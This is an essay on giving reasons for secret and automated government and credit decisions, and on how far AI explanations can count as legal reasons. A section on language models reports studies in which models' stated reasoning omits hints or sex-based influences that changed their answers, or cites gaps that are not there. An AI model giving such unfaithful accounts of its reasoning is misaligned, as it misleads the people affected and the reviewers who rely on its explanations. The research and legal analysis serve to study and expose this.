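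According to the Federation of American Scientists' *No Fly List*, the second letter also gives the criterion the person meets, but the government promised a summary only "to the extent feasible". A listed person therefore learns their status, the official category of threat and perhaps a few facts. They have no right to see the evidence, to be told every reason, to have a live hearing or to question witnesses.

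The facts disclosed can be very few. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represented Mashal's group, told The Intercept (2015) that one client had received a single cryptic sentence saying that he had visited a particular country in a particular year. He could explain the trip but could not respond to whatever the government thought he did there, which is roughly the problem that the British minimum-disclosure cases try to fix.

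Some of the plaintiffs also challenged the new procedure, seeking full reasons, a live hearing and a stricter standard of proof. In *Kashem v Barr* (2019), the federal appeals court for the western states ruled against them, holding that the government's interest in protecting intelligence justified the limits and that the procedure was fair enough as applied to them. The plaintiffs had also pointed out that a listing is a prediction about what someone might do. Their expert, the forensic psychiatrist Marc Sageman, argued that the government had never properly tested how often its predictions were wrong. A summary of one person's travels could not show that error rate, and a traveller flagged by a risk model would face the same difficulty.

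American appeals courts disagree about how much agencies must disclose in national security cases. According to Koppuzha, the Ninth Circuit has said that agencies should give people some sense of the classified case against them, through summaries or security-cleared lawyers, while the D.C. Circuit has held that agencies need not reveal any classified information. Koppuzha argues that the D.C. Circuit's rule rewards agencies for classifying too much. This is persuasive because the same officials often make the decision and control the classification of the evidence for it.

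*FBI v Fikre* (2024) shows that an agency cannot count on ending a lawsuit by removing someone from a secret list without explanation. Yonas Fikre, an American citizen, said that FBI agents in Sudan told him he was on the No Fly List and offered to help him get off it if he informed on members of his mosque in Oregon. He sued. In 2016 the government removed him without giving a reason and asked the courts to dismiss the case. An official declared that Fikre would not be put back on the list based on the information then available. The Supreme Court unanimously held that this was not enough. The government had not said what he did to be listed, so nobody could tell whether it would list him again for doing the same thing. Two justices added that the government need not always disclose classified information to end a case this way.

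### Reasons that only insiders read

The No Fly summaries show how little information public reasons can contain. Deeks asks whether it still helps for officials to write full reasons and keep them secret. Deeks accepts that public reasons are almost always better, so the comparison is between secret reasons and none.

The argument depends on the audience inside government. An official who must justify a decision to colleagues has to gather facts, consult experts and expect objections. If a general explains in a secret memo why he is releasing one prisoner, his colleagues will expect him to treat the next similar prisoner the same way, and will ask questions if he doesn't. Officials also know that secrets leak. A former CIA lawyer described asking how the public would react if a plan appeared in the *Washington Post*. American rules also provide for most classified records to become public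 after 25 years. Deeks suggests that secret reasons may even be franker than public ones, because officials aren't writing to please voters.

Some duties to give reasons in secret already exist. Deeks (2020), in *The Importance of Giving Reasons (Even in Secret)*, gives the example of the Obama administration's state secrets policy, which required an agency that wanted to withhold evidence from a court to explain to the Justice Department why disclosure would cause significant harm. Deeks also wants Congress to require written reasons when the government uses classified evidence against someone's liberty or property and a judge will review that evidence in private.

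Deeks concedes that giving reasons in secret disciplines officials only weakly. Colleagues may share the same assumptions or be afraid to object, as when officials relied for years on secret Justice Department memos that approved harsh interrogation. The reasons can also be minimal. An official who classifies a document may need to write only "section 1.4(b)" on a form. Much of the direct evidence that secret reasons work comes from people who used to write or read them in government.

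MI5 and the police secretly recorded in writing their reasons for seeking the journalist Vincent Kearney's phone data, but they did not properly justify the intrusion. The documents survived, but they helped expose the failure only years later, when the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, an outside body, read them and could see what was missing.

A Canadian case from 1999 supports the same conclusion. Mavis Baker, a Jamaican woman with children born in Canada, was trying to avoid deportation. An immigration officer wrote notes about her for a superior that dwelt on her mental illness and the number of her children. The superior read the notes and refused her application. After her lawyer obtained the notes, the Supreme Court of Canada treated them as the reasons for the decision and found that they gave an impression of bias.

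| Who reads the full reasons | Better decisions | Review | Respect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person affected | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A judge, while the person gets a summary | Yes, if officials expect scrutiny | Yes, but with limited help from the person | Partly |
| Only a judge or inspector | Yes, if officials expect scrutiny | Yes, but without the person's answer | No |
| Only colleagues | Sometimes | Only internal | No |
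| Nobody | Very little | No | No |

If no outsider ever reads the reasons, the first two purposes both fail over time. Officials never hear that a reason was wrong, so they learn which wording gets a form approved rather than which judgments were sound. Their reasoning may get worse even as they write more of it down. The purpose of showing respect fails earlier, as soon as the person no longer receives the reasons.

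### When an official adopts a score

A score complicates the duty to give reasons because it comes without any. If a statute gives a decision to an official, the official's reasons are the ones that count, even if a machine did most of the sorting. English courts have long insisted that whoever holds a power must exercise it themselves. In *Lavender* (1970), the housing minister refused permission to dig gravel on good farmland because his policy was to refuse unless the agriculture minister had no objection. The court quashed the refusal because the agriculture minister had in effect made the housing minister's decision.

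Officials may still adopt someone else's reasoning, as the Canadian official did with her analyst's report and as councillors do with a planning officer's. This works because the report contains an argument that a court can examine. If an official adopts only a score of 87, the court has no reasons to review unless the system also records what produced the score or the official adds an explanation.

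The usual rule, that officials must explain rejecting advice, therefore needs to be reversed when the advice comes without reasons. The Dover judges saw a particular need for an explanation when councillors rejected their officers' advice, because the officers' report already explained a decision that followed it. Officials using the Home Office's IPIC tool must likewise explain only their rejections. But when a recommendation is unexplained, accepting it leaves a later reviewer with no reasons to read.

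A useful record would contain, from the time of the decision:

- the score, the threshold and the version of the model;
- the personal data the model used, as it stood that day, with the date and source of each item;
- what the official could see on the screen, including any factors the system highlighted;
- the legal test, and the official's own reasons for thinking that this person met it;
- anything the official checked besides the score, or a statement that they checked nothing;
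- what the agency told the person, and why it withheld the rest.

The system can save the first three items automatically. The official has to write the next two, and should do so before marking the record, because judges treat late reasons with suspicion. The last item lets a reviewer compare the letter with the file, which Nadia's lawyers cannot do.

Suppose the official's note on Nadia reads "Score 87, above threshold, mark." A tribunal that opened the file would not learn why the model gave her that score. If the official had to name the main fact behind the score and say why it matters, the note might instead read "Phone number matches a suspect in an investigation that closed four years ago; no other link found." After writing that, the official might well ask whether the number had changed hands. If the official didn't ask, a judge or inspector could still see how old the match was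 and ask Nadia when she got the number.

Writing these notes would be a modest amount of work for a model that flags few people. At ten minutes a note, the model that flagged about 1,090 of a million travellers would create about 180 hours of work, or roughly five weeks for one official. Software that sorts every visa application would create far more, and officials would turn to stock phrases like those in Chinook. An agency could write full notes only for decisions that go against someone, and keep just the automatic record for the rest.

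None of this helps if the agency deletes the record first. The Dover council had three years to reconstruct its reasons but did not try, and the Supreme Court doubted that anyone could have reconstructed them from the minutes. A secret decision may take much longer than three years to come to light, as the decisions about Kearney did. The agency should keep the record of Nadia's score at least until the mark no longer affects her and she can no longer bring a claim.

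## Whether an AI system's explanation can count as a reason

An official can write "phone number matches a suspect" next to Nadia's score only if there is evidence that the match raised the score. With a simple points system, the official can find that evidence in the rules. With a machine-learning model, the agency needs a post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method or the model itself accounts for the output afterwards.

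The law on reasons suggests two tests for an AI system's explanation. It must give the actual ground for the decision, which is why *Ermakov* stops a council from substituting a better one later. Researchers call this property faithfulness. The explanation must also bear on whether the decision was justified, so that someone can dispute it. An explanation can pass one test and fail the other. "Your surname added 30 points" may be faithful but justifies nothing. "You missed three payments" would justify refusing a loan, but the payments may not have affected the model's output. The experts whom Schmude and colleagues interviewed similarly distinguished descriptive from normative explanations.

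Suppose decision-support software attributes Nadia's score to her travel pattern, and the official marks her record for that reason. The letter citing her travel then gives the official's real reason, even if the phone number produced the score. A court that looks only at the official's reasons, as the Canadian court did in the Chinook case, would find nothing wrong. A reviewer therefore has to test the software's explanation as well as the letter.

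### Scores for each input

Feature attribution gives each input a number for how far it moved the output. One widely used method, SHAP, borrows its arithmetic from game theory, where it divides a shared profit among the players. As State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues explain in *The explanation dialogues* (2025), each input gets a positive or negative contribution, and the contributions add up. Suppose the border agency's model uses only two facts and flags anyone who scores above 80:

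| Traveller | Score |
|---|---|
| No phone match, few trips | 17 |
| Phone match only | 27 |
| Frequent short trips only | 27 |
| Both (Nadia) | 87 |

The phone match adds 10 points for someone who rarely travels and 60 for someone who makes frequent short trips. If Nadia is compared with a traveller who has neither feature and scores 17, SHAP gives the phone match the average of those two figures, 35, and gives the trips 35 as well, which adds up to her score of 87. The figures 10, 60 and 35 are all correct, but they answer slightly different questions. An agency that would rather not discuss the phone number could truthfully write that Nadia's trips added 60 points, since she would have scored 27 without them. It could also use SHAP but compare her only with people whose phone numbers match, which would give the trips all 60 points and the phone number none.

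Explanation methods also disagree on real data. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) compares four of them on one person's result from a model that predicted income from 12 inputs. One version of SHAP gave a large share of the credit to the first input, while DiCE gave the most to the ninth. The paper argues that a complicated model generally has no single true internal reason for its output, even for an expert who can examine it.

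Attribution does little to meet the second test. Nadia can't tell from "Phone match: 35 points" whether a match is good evidence of smuggling or how old the match is. It would still help her, because it names the phone number and she could produce her contract. Such a list may help other people less. State and colleagues showed legal experts several types of explanation for a credit decision, and the experts found them hard to understand and lacking in information. The study was small, with nine completed questionnaires and six interviews, and the researchers could not conclude that any of the methods complied with EU data protection law.

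### What would have changed the result

A counterfactual explanation names a change that would have altered the decision, such as an income 5,000 higher that would have led to acceptance. A program finds one by searching for similar inputs that produce a different result. Anyone who can run the model can check the claim, so counterfactuals are more faithful to the model than attributions are.

However, several counterfactuals are usually true at once. Nadia would not have been flagged if there had been no phone match, or if she had taken fewer short trips, because either change alone lowers her score to 27. If she were told the first, she would look for her phone contract, but the second would sound like advice to fly less.

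Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish recourse, which is advice on getting a better result next time, from contesting a decision, which means trying to undo it. Recourse takes the decision as correct. Programs that generate counterfactuals mostly serve recourse, so they favour things people can change, such as their savings, but the facts that make a decision unlawful, such as race, are mostly things they can't.

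Huang and Grote consider three grounds for a challenge, and counterfactuals work best against one of them, discrimination, since "if you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" may be enough by itself. But the applicant has to be given that particular counterfactual. A black woman might find that changing only her race or only her sex makes no difference, but that changing both would get her the interview. With ten such characteristics, there would be 1,023 combinations to check.

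The second ground is that a generally accurate model doesn't fit this person. Huang and Grote imagine a vegan whom a model rates as likely to suffer chronic fatigue, presumably because vegan diets are often low in iron. But he has thalassaemia, a blood condition that tends to leave patients with too much iron. Only someone who knows the medicine could spot the mistake from the counterfactual "if you were not vegan".

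The third ground is a mistake in the data, as in Nadia's case. If a bank has recorded the wrong debts for a mortgage applicant, a counterfactual explanation will reveal the error only if it mentions debt. Showing the applicant her record would be quicker and more reliable.

### An error somewhere nearby

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, argue that popular explanation methods cannot show that a particular decision was wrong. They trained a model on 1,000 German credit records. It refused one applicant a loan of 1,344 but would have accepted the same applicant for 1,382. Asking for 38 more shouldn't make a borrower safer, so at least one of these decisions is wrong. The mistake could be refusing the smaller loan or accepting the larger one. If only the acceptance is wrong, the refusal was correct, and the mistake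 would benefit a different applicant.

Similar limits have been proved for LIME, which fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour around one person, and for Anchors, which looks for a set of facts that is enough to fix the result. If an explanation from either method conflicts with common sense, that proves at most that the model errs for some similar person. The example came from a deliberately overgrown decision tree that was right 68 per cent of the time, on data where approving everybody would have been right 70 per cent of the time. It doesn't show how often better models behave like this, but the proofs don't depend on the example.

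The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because Huang and Grote ask what would justify reviewing a decision, while Freiesleben and colleagues ask what would justify reversing it. The odd result about the extra 38 would justify a review but not a reversal. Similarly, a claimant in English judicial review needs only an arguable case at the start but needs proof to win.

To reverse a decision, Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence, each of which should persuade the people responsible by their own standards.

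The simplest challenge is to show that an input was wrong. Suppose Nadia proves that the phone number wasn't hers at the time of the investigation, and the model gives her a score of 27 without the match. The agency could then defend the flag only by questioning its own model. To make this challenge, she would need to see the data about her and have someone rerun the model with the correction.

A person can also contest a decision with relevant evidence that the model never considered. A student whom software accuses of cheating can produce dated drafts, and Nadia can produce her employer's letter about her trips. Because no model includes the new fact, nobody can calculate how far it should move the score. The person has to argue for how much it should count, and the agency has to consider that argument.

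The third is predictive multiplicity, which means that models with about the same overall accuracy reach opposite results for some people. Arbitrary choices that developers make in training, such as the random numbers that the training starts from, can cause these differences.

Suppose the agency trains 100 models by the same process, and 60 of them flag a traveller. If she should be flagged, 40 models are wrong about her; otherwise, 60 are. If the agency has no reason to prefer the model it deployed, that model has at least a 40 per cent chance of being wrong about her. In such cases the chance of error is always at least the smaller share, and it can be higher, because all 100 models can agree and be wrong.

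That would probably happen to Nadia. All 100 models would receive the same phone match, so most or all would flag her, and the test would show little disagreement. Freiesleben and colleagues' calculation assumes the data are correct. They also want the agency to draw the comparison models at random and without regard to the person's data, because otherwise it could choose models that agree with its own.

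Disagreement between models might not persuade an English court. Under rationality review, two reasonable officials can reach opposite conclusions on the same facts, and an agency could claim the same latitude for its software. The comparison is weak, because an official who decides a close question exercises judgement, and drawing a random number involves none. A claimant would do better to challenge the official for relying on a flag without knowing that 40 of 100 equally good models disagreed with it.

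### Choosing a flattering explanation

All of this evidence comes from whoever runs the model. Bordt and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that most research on explanations assumed that everyone involved wanted them to be accurate, as engineers do when they fix their own software. But a bank that explains a refusal to a customer who may sue wants an explanation that won't help her case. The bank can choose the explanation method, its settings and the comparison group, and can even adjust the model, usually without outsiders being able to tell. Bordt and colleagues concluded that post-hoc explanations are unsuitable for disputes, and that an examiner with enough access to test an explanation would usually do better to test the decisions directly.

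Huang and Grote take up the later term "explanation hacking", which Sullivan and Kasirzadeh used for the practice in 2025. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh would require the explanation that best helps the person understand why the model reached its result. Huang and Grote object that this may leave out the most useful fact. If a different race would have changed the outcome, an applicant should be able to rely on that even if race wasn't the main factor.

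They would instead let people ask the model up to a fixed number of their own questions, with help from a case worker who understands the law and the software. Without a limit, somebody could use the answers to reconstruct the model or infer private information about other people. Even a low limit might be too high for the border agency, since the smuggling ring's twenty couriers could pool their questions. A special advocate could ask the questions in a closed hearing, where the answers would stay secret.

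### When a language model writes the reasons

Language models can produce something that looks much more like a legal reason. Many write out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer, and any of them will explain an answer on request. This text discusses evidence and rules, so it bears on whether the answer is justified in a way that "35 points" does not. But it may not describe what produced the answer.

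*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes incomplete explanations, which omit something that influenced the answer, from unsound ones, which cite something that did not. In its example, a model compares a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job and favours the woman by 74 per cent to 26. If the model's explanation mentions only her problem-solving skills, but swapping the candidates' sexes would reverse the result, the explanation is incomplete because it omits the influence of sex, which may be unlawful.

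The usual way to look for omissions in a model's explanation is to plant a hint. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 openly available reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, with and without hints pointing to a particular answer. When a hint changed the answer, the model's reasoning mentioned the hint in 39.7 per cent of cases for the worst model and 89.9 per cent for the best. An earlier test of two models found rates of 25 per cent for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1.

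Using a keyword search, Young found that models mentioned the hint in about 87.5 per cent of their working but only 28.6 per cent of their final answers. This matters especially to people who receive decisions, because they normally see the final answer. Young infers that the models suppress what they recognise, but a keyword count cannot establish that. The exact rates are also uncertain, since three ways of classifying the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

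*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to this way of measuring, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. That is a fair point about the reasoning that does appear, but a court would still care about the omission if the law forbids the unmentioned influence.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested instead whether explanations help an observer predict what a model will do. They gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, questions about real or realistic cases, such as whether a patient has heart disease. Five other models then predicted each model's answer to a slightly different case, first without its explanation and then with it. The researchers measured what share of the possible improvement the explanation produced. If predictions are right 70 per cent of the time without the explanation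 and 80 per cent with it, that share is a third.

The 18 models' explanations closed between 11 and 37 per cent of the gap. They also worked better than explanations written by other models that had given the same answer, which suggests they carry some information about the model that produced them. But between 5 and 15 per cent of them were highly misleading, meaning they led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

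In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should go straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men. A judge who saw only the first answer would have had no reason to suspect that sex, rather than a neutral principle, had decided the matter. Such cases weren't typical of the study. On predictions of income, changing a person's sex, race or age didn't make misleading explanations more likely, but changing their education or occupation did.

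These are averages, and a tribunal has to decide a single case. If a model's explanations usually help, its explanation is worth hearing, like evidence from a witness who is usually reliable. But the tribunal can't tell from the text whether this particular explanation is misleading.

Officials often refuse an application because something is missing from it. Rastogi (2026) tested reasons of this kind in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* Small open models chose between possible answers to quiz questions and stated what a rejected answer's description lacked. About 32 per cent of the specific complaints were false, because the description did contain the fact. Where a fact really was missing, Rastogi added it and asked again. In one group of models, this changed the choice more than adding an irrelevant sentence did, which suggests that the stated reason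 had some effect. A second group showed no clear difference. In another version of the test, even an irrelevant sentence changed the choice more often when Rastogi added it to the rejected answer than to one the model hadn't mentioned. The results come from quiz questions and small models, so they are weak evidence of how often a stronger system would invent a gap in a visa application.

Examining a model's internal activity may not settle whether its explanation counts as a reason either. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested three tools that translate this activity into words or labelled concepts. An AI agent had to predict whether a given edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. The agent did no better with any of the tools than it did by reading the conversation alone, though the same kinds of tool had helped in earlier tests on models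 trained to hide something.

Making the edit and running the model again was more informative. In one case, a model misdescribed a piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed two of the code's parameters. A full investigation of this kind cost one or two dollars. A tribunal that wanted to know whether an applicant's nationality had affected an AI summary could order the same kind of experiment. The agency would need to have kept the original prompt and model version, and it would have to repeat each run many times because the output varies.

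### Courts that restricted such systems

Two courts have responded to the problem by limiting which systems the state may use. In June 2018 the French Constitutional Council, which reviews statutes, upheld a law that let public bodies make more decisions about individuals by algorithm alone. It did so on the basis that an authority must be able to explain to people, in detail and intelligibly, how the system handled their case. An authority therefore cannot rely solely on an algorithm that revises its own rules without the authority's control and approval.

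The decision also bars an authority from making individual decisions by algorithm alone if it can't disclose how the algorithm works without revealing a protected secret, such as one concerning defence or state security. In France, secrecy can therefore prevent the state from fully automating a decision, whereas in Britain it mostly excuses the state from answering. But the French restriction doesn't apply when an official takes part in the decision, as one did by marking Nadia's record.

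In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), a Belgian human rights group challenged the EU's system for screening air passengers. EU law lets governments compare bookings with databases and with "pre-determined" criteria. The EU's Court of Justice reasoned that criteria are not pre-determined if a self-learning system can change them, or the weight it gives them, by itself. It added that because AI is opaque, it might be impossible to understand why a program had flagged someone. Passengers could then lose their right to an effective remedy, particularly if they wanted to show discrimination.

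Officials must also check every match individually before acting on it. The court noted that at least five of every six people flagged by the automated screening in 2018 and 2019 turned out on review to be false matches. Passengers need not be told the criteria at first, but they must be able to understand how the criteria and programs work well enough to decide whether to sue. If a passenger sues, the judge must be able to examine the criteria and the evidence. The passenger must also be able to examine them, unless state security is at risk.

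The ban on self-learning covers less than it seems to, because developers usually train a risk model and fix its criteria before deploying it. If an official approves each new version, the model isn't changing its own criteria. The court's point about opacity would still apply, since a fixed model can be just as hard to explain. But the judges didn't say whether opacity alone rules a system out. The ruling doesn't bind British courts, because it came after Britain left the EU.

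Bordt and colleagues write that the only way to leave the operator no discretion is to forbid black boxes and use models that people can read. The four-line table of travellers' scores is such a model. Everyone can see that the phone match matters only in combination with frequent trips, so a company or agency can't choose how to explain a score. The table would still have flagged Nadia on old data, but an official reading it would know to check the phone number. The EU has mostly demanded explanations instead, as its highest court did for credit scores in *Dun & Bradstreet* (2025).

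### Whether human reasons are any better

Huang and Grote report that some critics of a right to explanation call it a double standard, because nobody demands as much of human institutions. Psychologists have long known that people misreport their own reasons. In an experiment from the 1970s, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the far right. When the researchers asked why, nobody mentioned its position. A border officer who says that Nadia seemed nervous may likewise have reacted to her accent without knowing it.

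This is a good argument against requiring software to meet a standard of perfect honesty that people don't meet, but a weaker one for treating a model's text as a reason. An official who gives a reason takes responsibility for it. Lawyers can question the official about it, and a court can punish a deliberate lie. No one is responsible for a model's explanation until an official has checked and adopted it, and until then it is only evidence of how the software behaved.

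Software does allow one test that is impossible with a human decision-maker. If the agency has kept the model and Nadia's data, it can rerun the model with a different phone number in seconds, and the score would be 27. It can't repeat the officer's first meeting with her to see whether a different phone number would have changed the outcome.

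## Explanation rights and trade secrets

Whether Nadia can make anyone rerun or explain the model depends on which law covers the decision. People in the EU have had a right to an explanation of some automated decisions since 2018, and in 2025 the EU's highest court ruled that a company can't refuse one simply by calling its software a trade secret. These rights work best against businesses such as credit agencies, but often get people nothing from police and intelligence agencies.

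### Who can ask for an explanation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied across the EU since 25 May 2018. Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. An organisation may make them only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) lets people subject to such decisions ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

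If "solely" meant that no human touched the case, companies could avoid these duties by having an employee sign each refusal. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) addressed a version of this problem in *SCHUFA* (2023). A lender had rejected a loan applicant after SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, gave the applicant a poor score. SCHUFA would not disclose how it weighted the data, and argued that it only supplied a number while the lender made the decision. On that view, nobody owed the applicant an explanation, because the agency had made no decision and the lender didn't know how the score was calculated. The court ruled that the score itself counts as the automated decision whenever the recipient "draws strongly" on it.

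The judges set no percentage for "strongly". In the German case, a low score led to refusal almost every time. An applicant who wants to rely on the ruling therefore needs to know how often staff follow the score, and the lender holds that figure. The case concerned a score that one company supplied to another. The reasoning seems to fit a score that an organisation produces for its own officials, but the judges didn't have to decide that.

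Britain has since rewritten its version of Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, organisations may generally make fully automated decisions, except with sensitive data such as health records, as long as they tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. A decision counts as fully automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. This is similar to the approach in *SCHUFA*, which does not bind British courts. But the Act also lets the Secretary of State define what counts as meaningful through regulations approved by Parliament. A government that uses decision-support software could therefore help decide when its own officials' review is meaningful.

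The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026. They do not apply to earlier decisions, as Erskine-Fox points out in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The Information Commissioner's Office opened a consultation on new guidance in March 2026.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 86*, covers decisions that an organisation makes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk AI system, even if a human makes the final choice. High-risk uses include credit scoring, recruitment, benefits, policing and border control. People who consider that such a decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper by the European consumers' organisation BEUC, notes that Article 86 applies only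 where no other EU law gives the same right. In practice, it should mostly help people whose cases a human decided with software's advice, because the GDPR already covers decisions made by software alone.

### When Article 86 starts

It is unclear when Article 86 starts to apply. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026. A few days before that date, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) enacted the postponement that the European Commission had proposed in 2025. For the uses that Article 86 covers, the rules that classify a system as high-risk and most duties for such systems now apply from 2 December 2027. The regulation did not amend Article 86 itself, and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* stresses that the delay is limited to the chapter on high-risk systems, which does not include Article 86.

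Someone refused a loan today could therefore argue that the right to an explanation already exists. The lender would answer that no system is legally "high-risk" until the classification rules apply. The lender's argument looks stronger because Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, but the text doesn't settle the question.

If a company puts a system into use before December 2027 and never significantly changes its design, the EU AI Act's duties may never apply to it. For such systems meant for public authorities, the *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, gives 2 August 2030 as the final date for compliance.

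In November 2024, a Bulgarian court sent the CJEU questions about Article 86 from a dispute between the phone company Yettel and a customer (CJEU's *YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025)). The CJEU rejected a related request as inadmissible in December 2025 because the Bulgarian court had not explained enough (CJEU's *YETTEL BULGARIA II* (2026)). Smith (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, concluded that neither the first request nor another from 2025 could yet succeed on Article 86.

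| Right | Whose decisions | Does it cover decisions that a human makes with software's advice? | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | Companies and most public bodies in the EU | Only if the human draws strongly on a score (*SCHUFA*) | 25 May 2018 |
| UK GDPR Articles 22A to 22D | Companies and most public bodies in the UK | Only if the human's part isn't meaningful | 5 February 2026 |
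| UK rules for police | Police and other law enforcement bodies | Same test, and only for adverse decisions | 5 February 2026 |
| AI Act Article 86 | Users of high-risk AI in the EU | Yes | Arguably 2 August 2026, more probably 2 December 2027; by 2 August 2030 for older public systems |

### Where national security and policing end the right

In the EU, the GDPR doesn't apply to national security, and the AI Act excludes systems used only for that purpose. A separate directive on police data restricts fully automated decisions, but its right of access doesn't include the logic behind them. Article 86 of the AI Act covers police and border systems, but it doesn't apply where EU law, or national law that complies with it, makes an exception.

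British police must normally provide the same four safeguards as a company. They can drop all four, including telling the person, if this is necessary to avoid prejudicing an investigation or crime prevention, or to protect public security, national security or other people's rights. An officer must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, and must be meaningfully involved. This review replaces the person's challenge. It could catch an obvious mismatch, but the officer would have no more information about Nadia's phone contract than the first officer did.

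MI5, MI6 and GCHQ have an even narrower definition. Since February 2026, their decisions have counted as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an "opportunity" to accept, reject or influence them. A decision would apparently fall outside the rule if an officer could have rejected a flag, even if the officer never looked at it.

The Data Protection Act 2018 gives people a broader right to reasons from these agencies than from a bank. When an agency applies the results of its data processing to someone, that person can ask for the reasoning behind the processing, whether or not a human was involved. But the agency can refuse if national security requires it, and a minister's certificate is conclusive evidence of that requirement unless a tribunal overturns the certificate. Other British public bodies can rely on a similar exemption from the ordinary data rules.

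Nadia would face several of these obstacles. The border agency would say that an official marked her record, so the decision wasn't automated. If she could show that officials accept almost every flag, she might prove that their review wasn't meaningful, but the agency has those figures. She would also have to show that repeated questioning is as serious as a legal effect. Even if she proved both points, the agency could claim that an answer would prejudice border security. A credit agency that had linked her phone number to a previous owner's debts would have far fewer ways to refuse her an explanation.

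### A phone contract for €10 a month

The leading case on such refusals involved an Austrian woman whom the judgment calls CK. A mobile phone company refused her a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her too great a risk. She complained to Austria's data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The company went to court, claiming that it did not have to disclose anything more because of a trade secret.

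According to the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), CK won that case in October 2019 but got no further explanation. The agency had told her that it gave certain social and demographic facts about her "equal weighting". The city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided this was enough. CK sued again, and the Vienna court found clear signs that the information was wrong, because the score the agency had disclosed showed very good credit, while the assessment behind the refusal had evidently produced the opposite result.

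The Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what CK needed. The expert's list was demanding:

- the personal data that the agency had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the formula;
- the value that the agency had given her for each factor;
- the ranges within which different facts earned the same value, such as bands of ages;
- the scores that the same formula had produced for the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation.

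The CJEU agreed that CK had "a genuine right to an explanation" but did not adopt the list. Even if the process is complex, the agency must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. Neither the formula nor a detailed account of every step would meet this duty, because neither is concise and intelligible to an ordinary person. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

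The company could still pick whichever true statement of this kind suited it. The words "actually applied" give CK some protection, since a company can't describe equal weighting if its software did something else. The ruling also required the agency to explain any difference between the score it showed her and the one it used against her.

Article 15 also entitles CK to a copy of the data about her, including the credit profile the agency generated, whether or not she receives an explanation.

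### How a trade secret reaches the judge

The Austrian law behind the agency's refusal generally denied access to personal data whenever it would reveal a business secret. The CJEU held that a member state cannot decide the outcome for every case in advance. Instead, a company that claims a secret must follow a procedure:

1. The company identifies the information that it considers protected, either as a trade secret or because it concerns other customers.
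2. It gives that information to the data protection regulator or the court.
3. The regulator or court weighs the company's interests and those of other customers against the person's right to know.
4. It decides how much the person may see. Trade secrets can limit the answer, but they should not lead to a refusal to provide any information.

This division of the material is sensible because telling someone like CK which facts counted against her rarely requires the formula, so most explanations will reveal little that a competitor could use. The formula matters when the dispute is about whether the explanation is true, as it was in CK's case. Someone then has to compare the company's account with its software and its other results, and under this procedure the regulator or judge may be the only one able to do so.

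The ruling gives little guidance on that stage. The Vienna court had asked what rights the excluded person keeps if only the court sees the secret. The CJEU merged this question with several others and answered only that the court must balance the interests. CMS's *CJEU landmark ruling on the right of access and automated decision-making* (2025), written by a law firm for companies, complains that the ruling also leaves it unclear how much a company must hand over and what will keep it safe.

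### What courts and regulators have done since

Within two weeks of the CJEU ruling, Austria's regulator, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade body for financial service providers about it. In September 2025 the regulator decided a case against the credit agency KSV1870 and an energy supplier that had rejected a customer after an automated credit check. PPC Land's *Austrian authority rules credit scoring fully automated decisions unlawful* reports that the regulator found the scoring unlawful, restricted it immediately and ordered both companies to disclose more. Noyb, the privacy group that brought the complaint, had also filed one in Sweden on the day of the CJEU ruling, against a bank that called its mortgage rate calculation a trade secret.

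Hamburg's regulator fined a financial company €492,000 that same month. The company's software had rejected credit card applicants with good credit scores, with no human involved. When the applicants asked why, the company sent boilerplate, according to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*.

In November 2025 the Wiesbaden court that had referred the *SCHUFA* case ruled that SCHUFA must explain an individual score of 85.96 per cent. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that the court faulted SCHUFA for not explaining the particular factors and their weight, and required the regulator to enforce the right to an explanation. The ruling requires more detail than a single statement about what would have changed the result.

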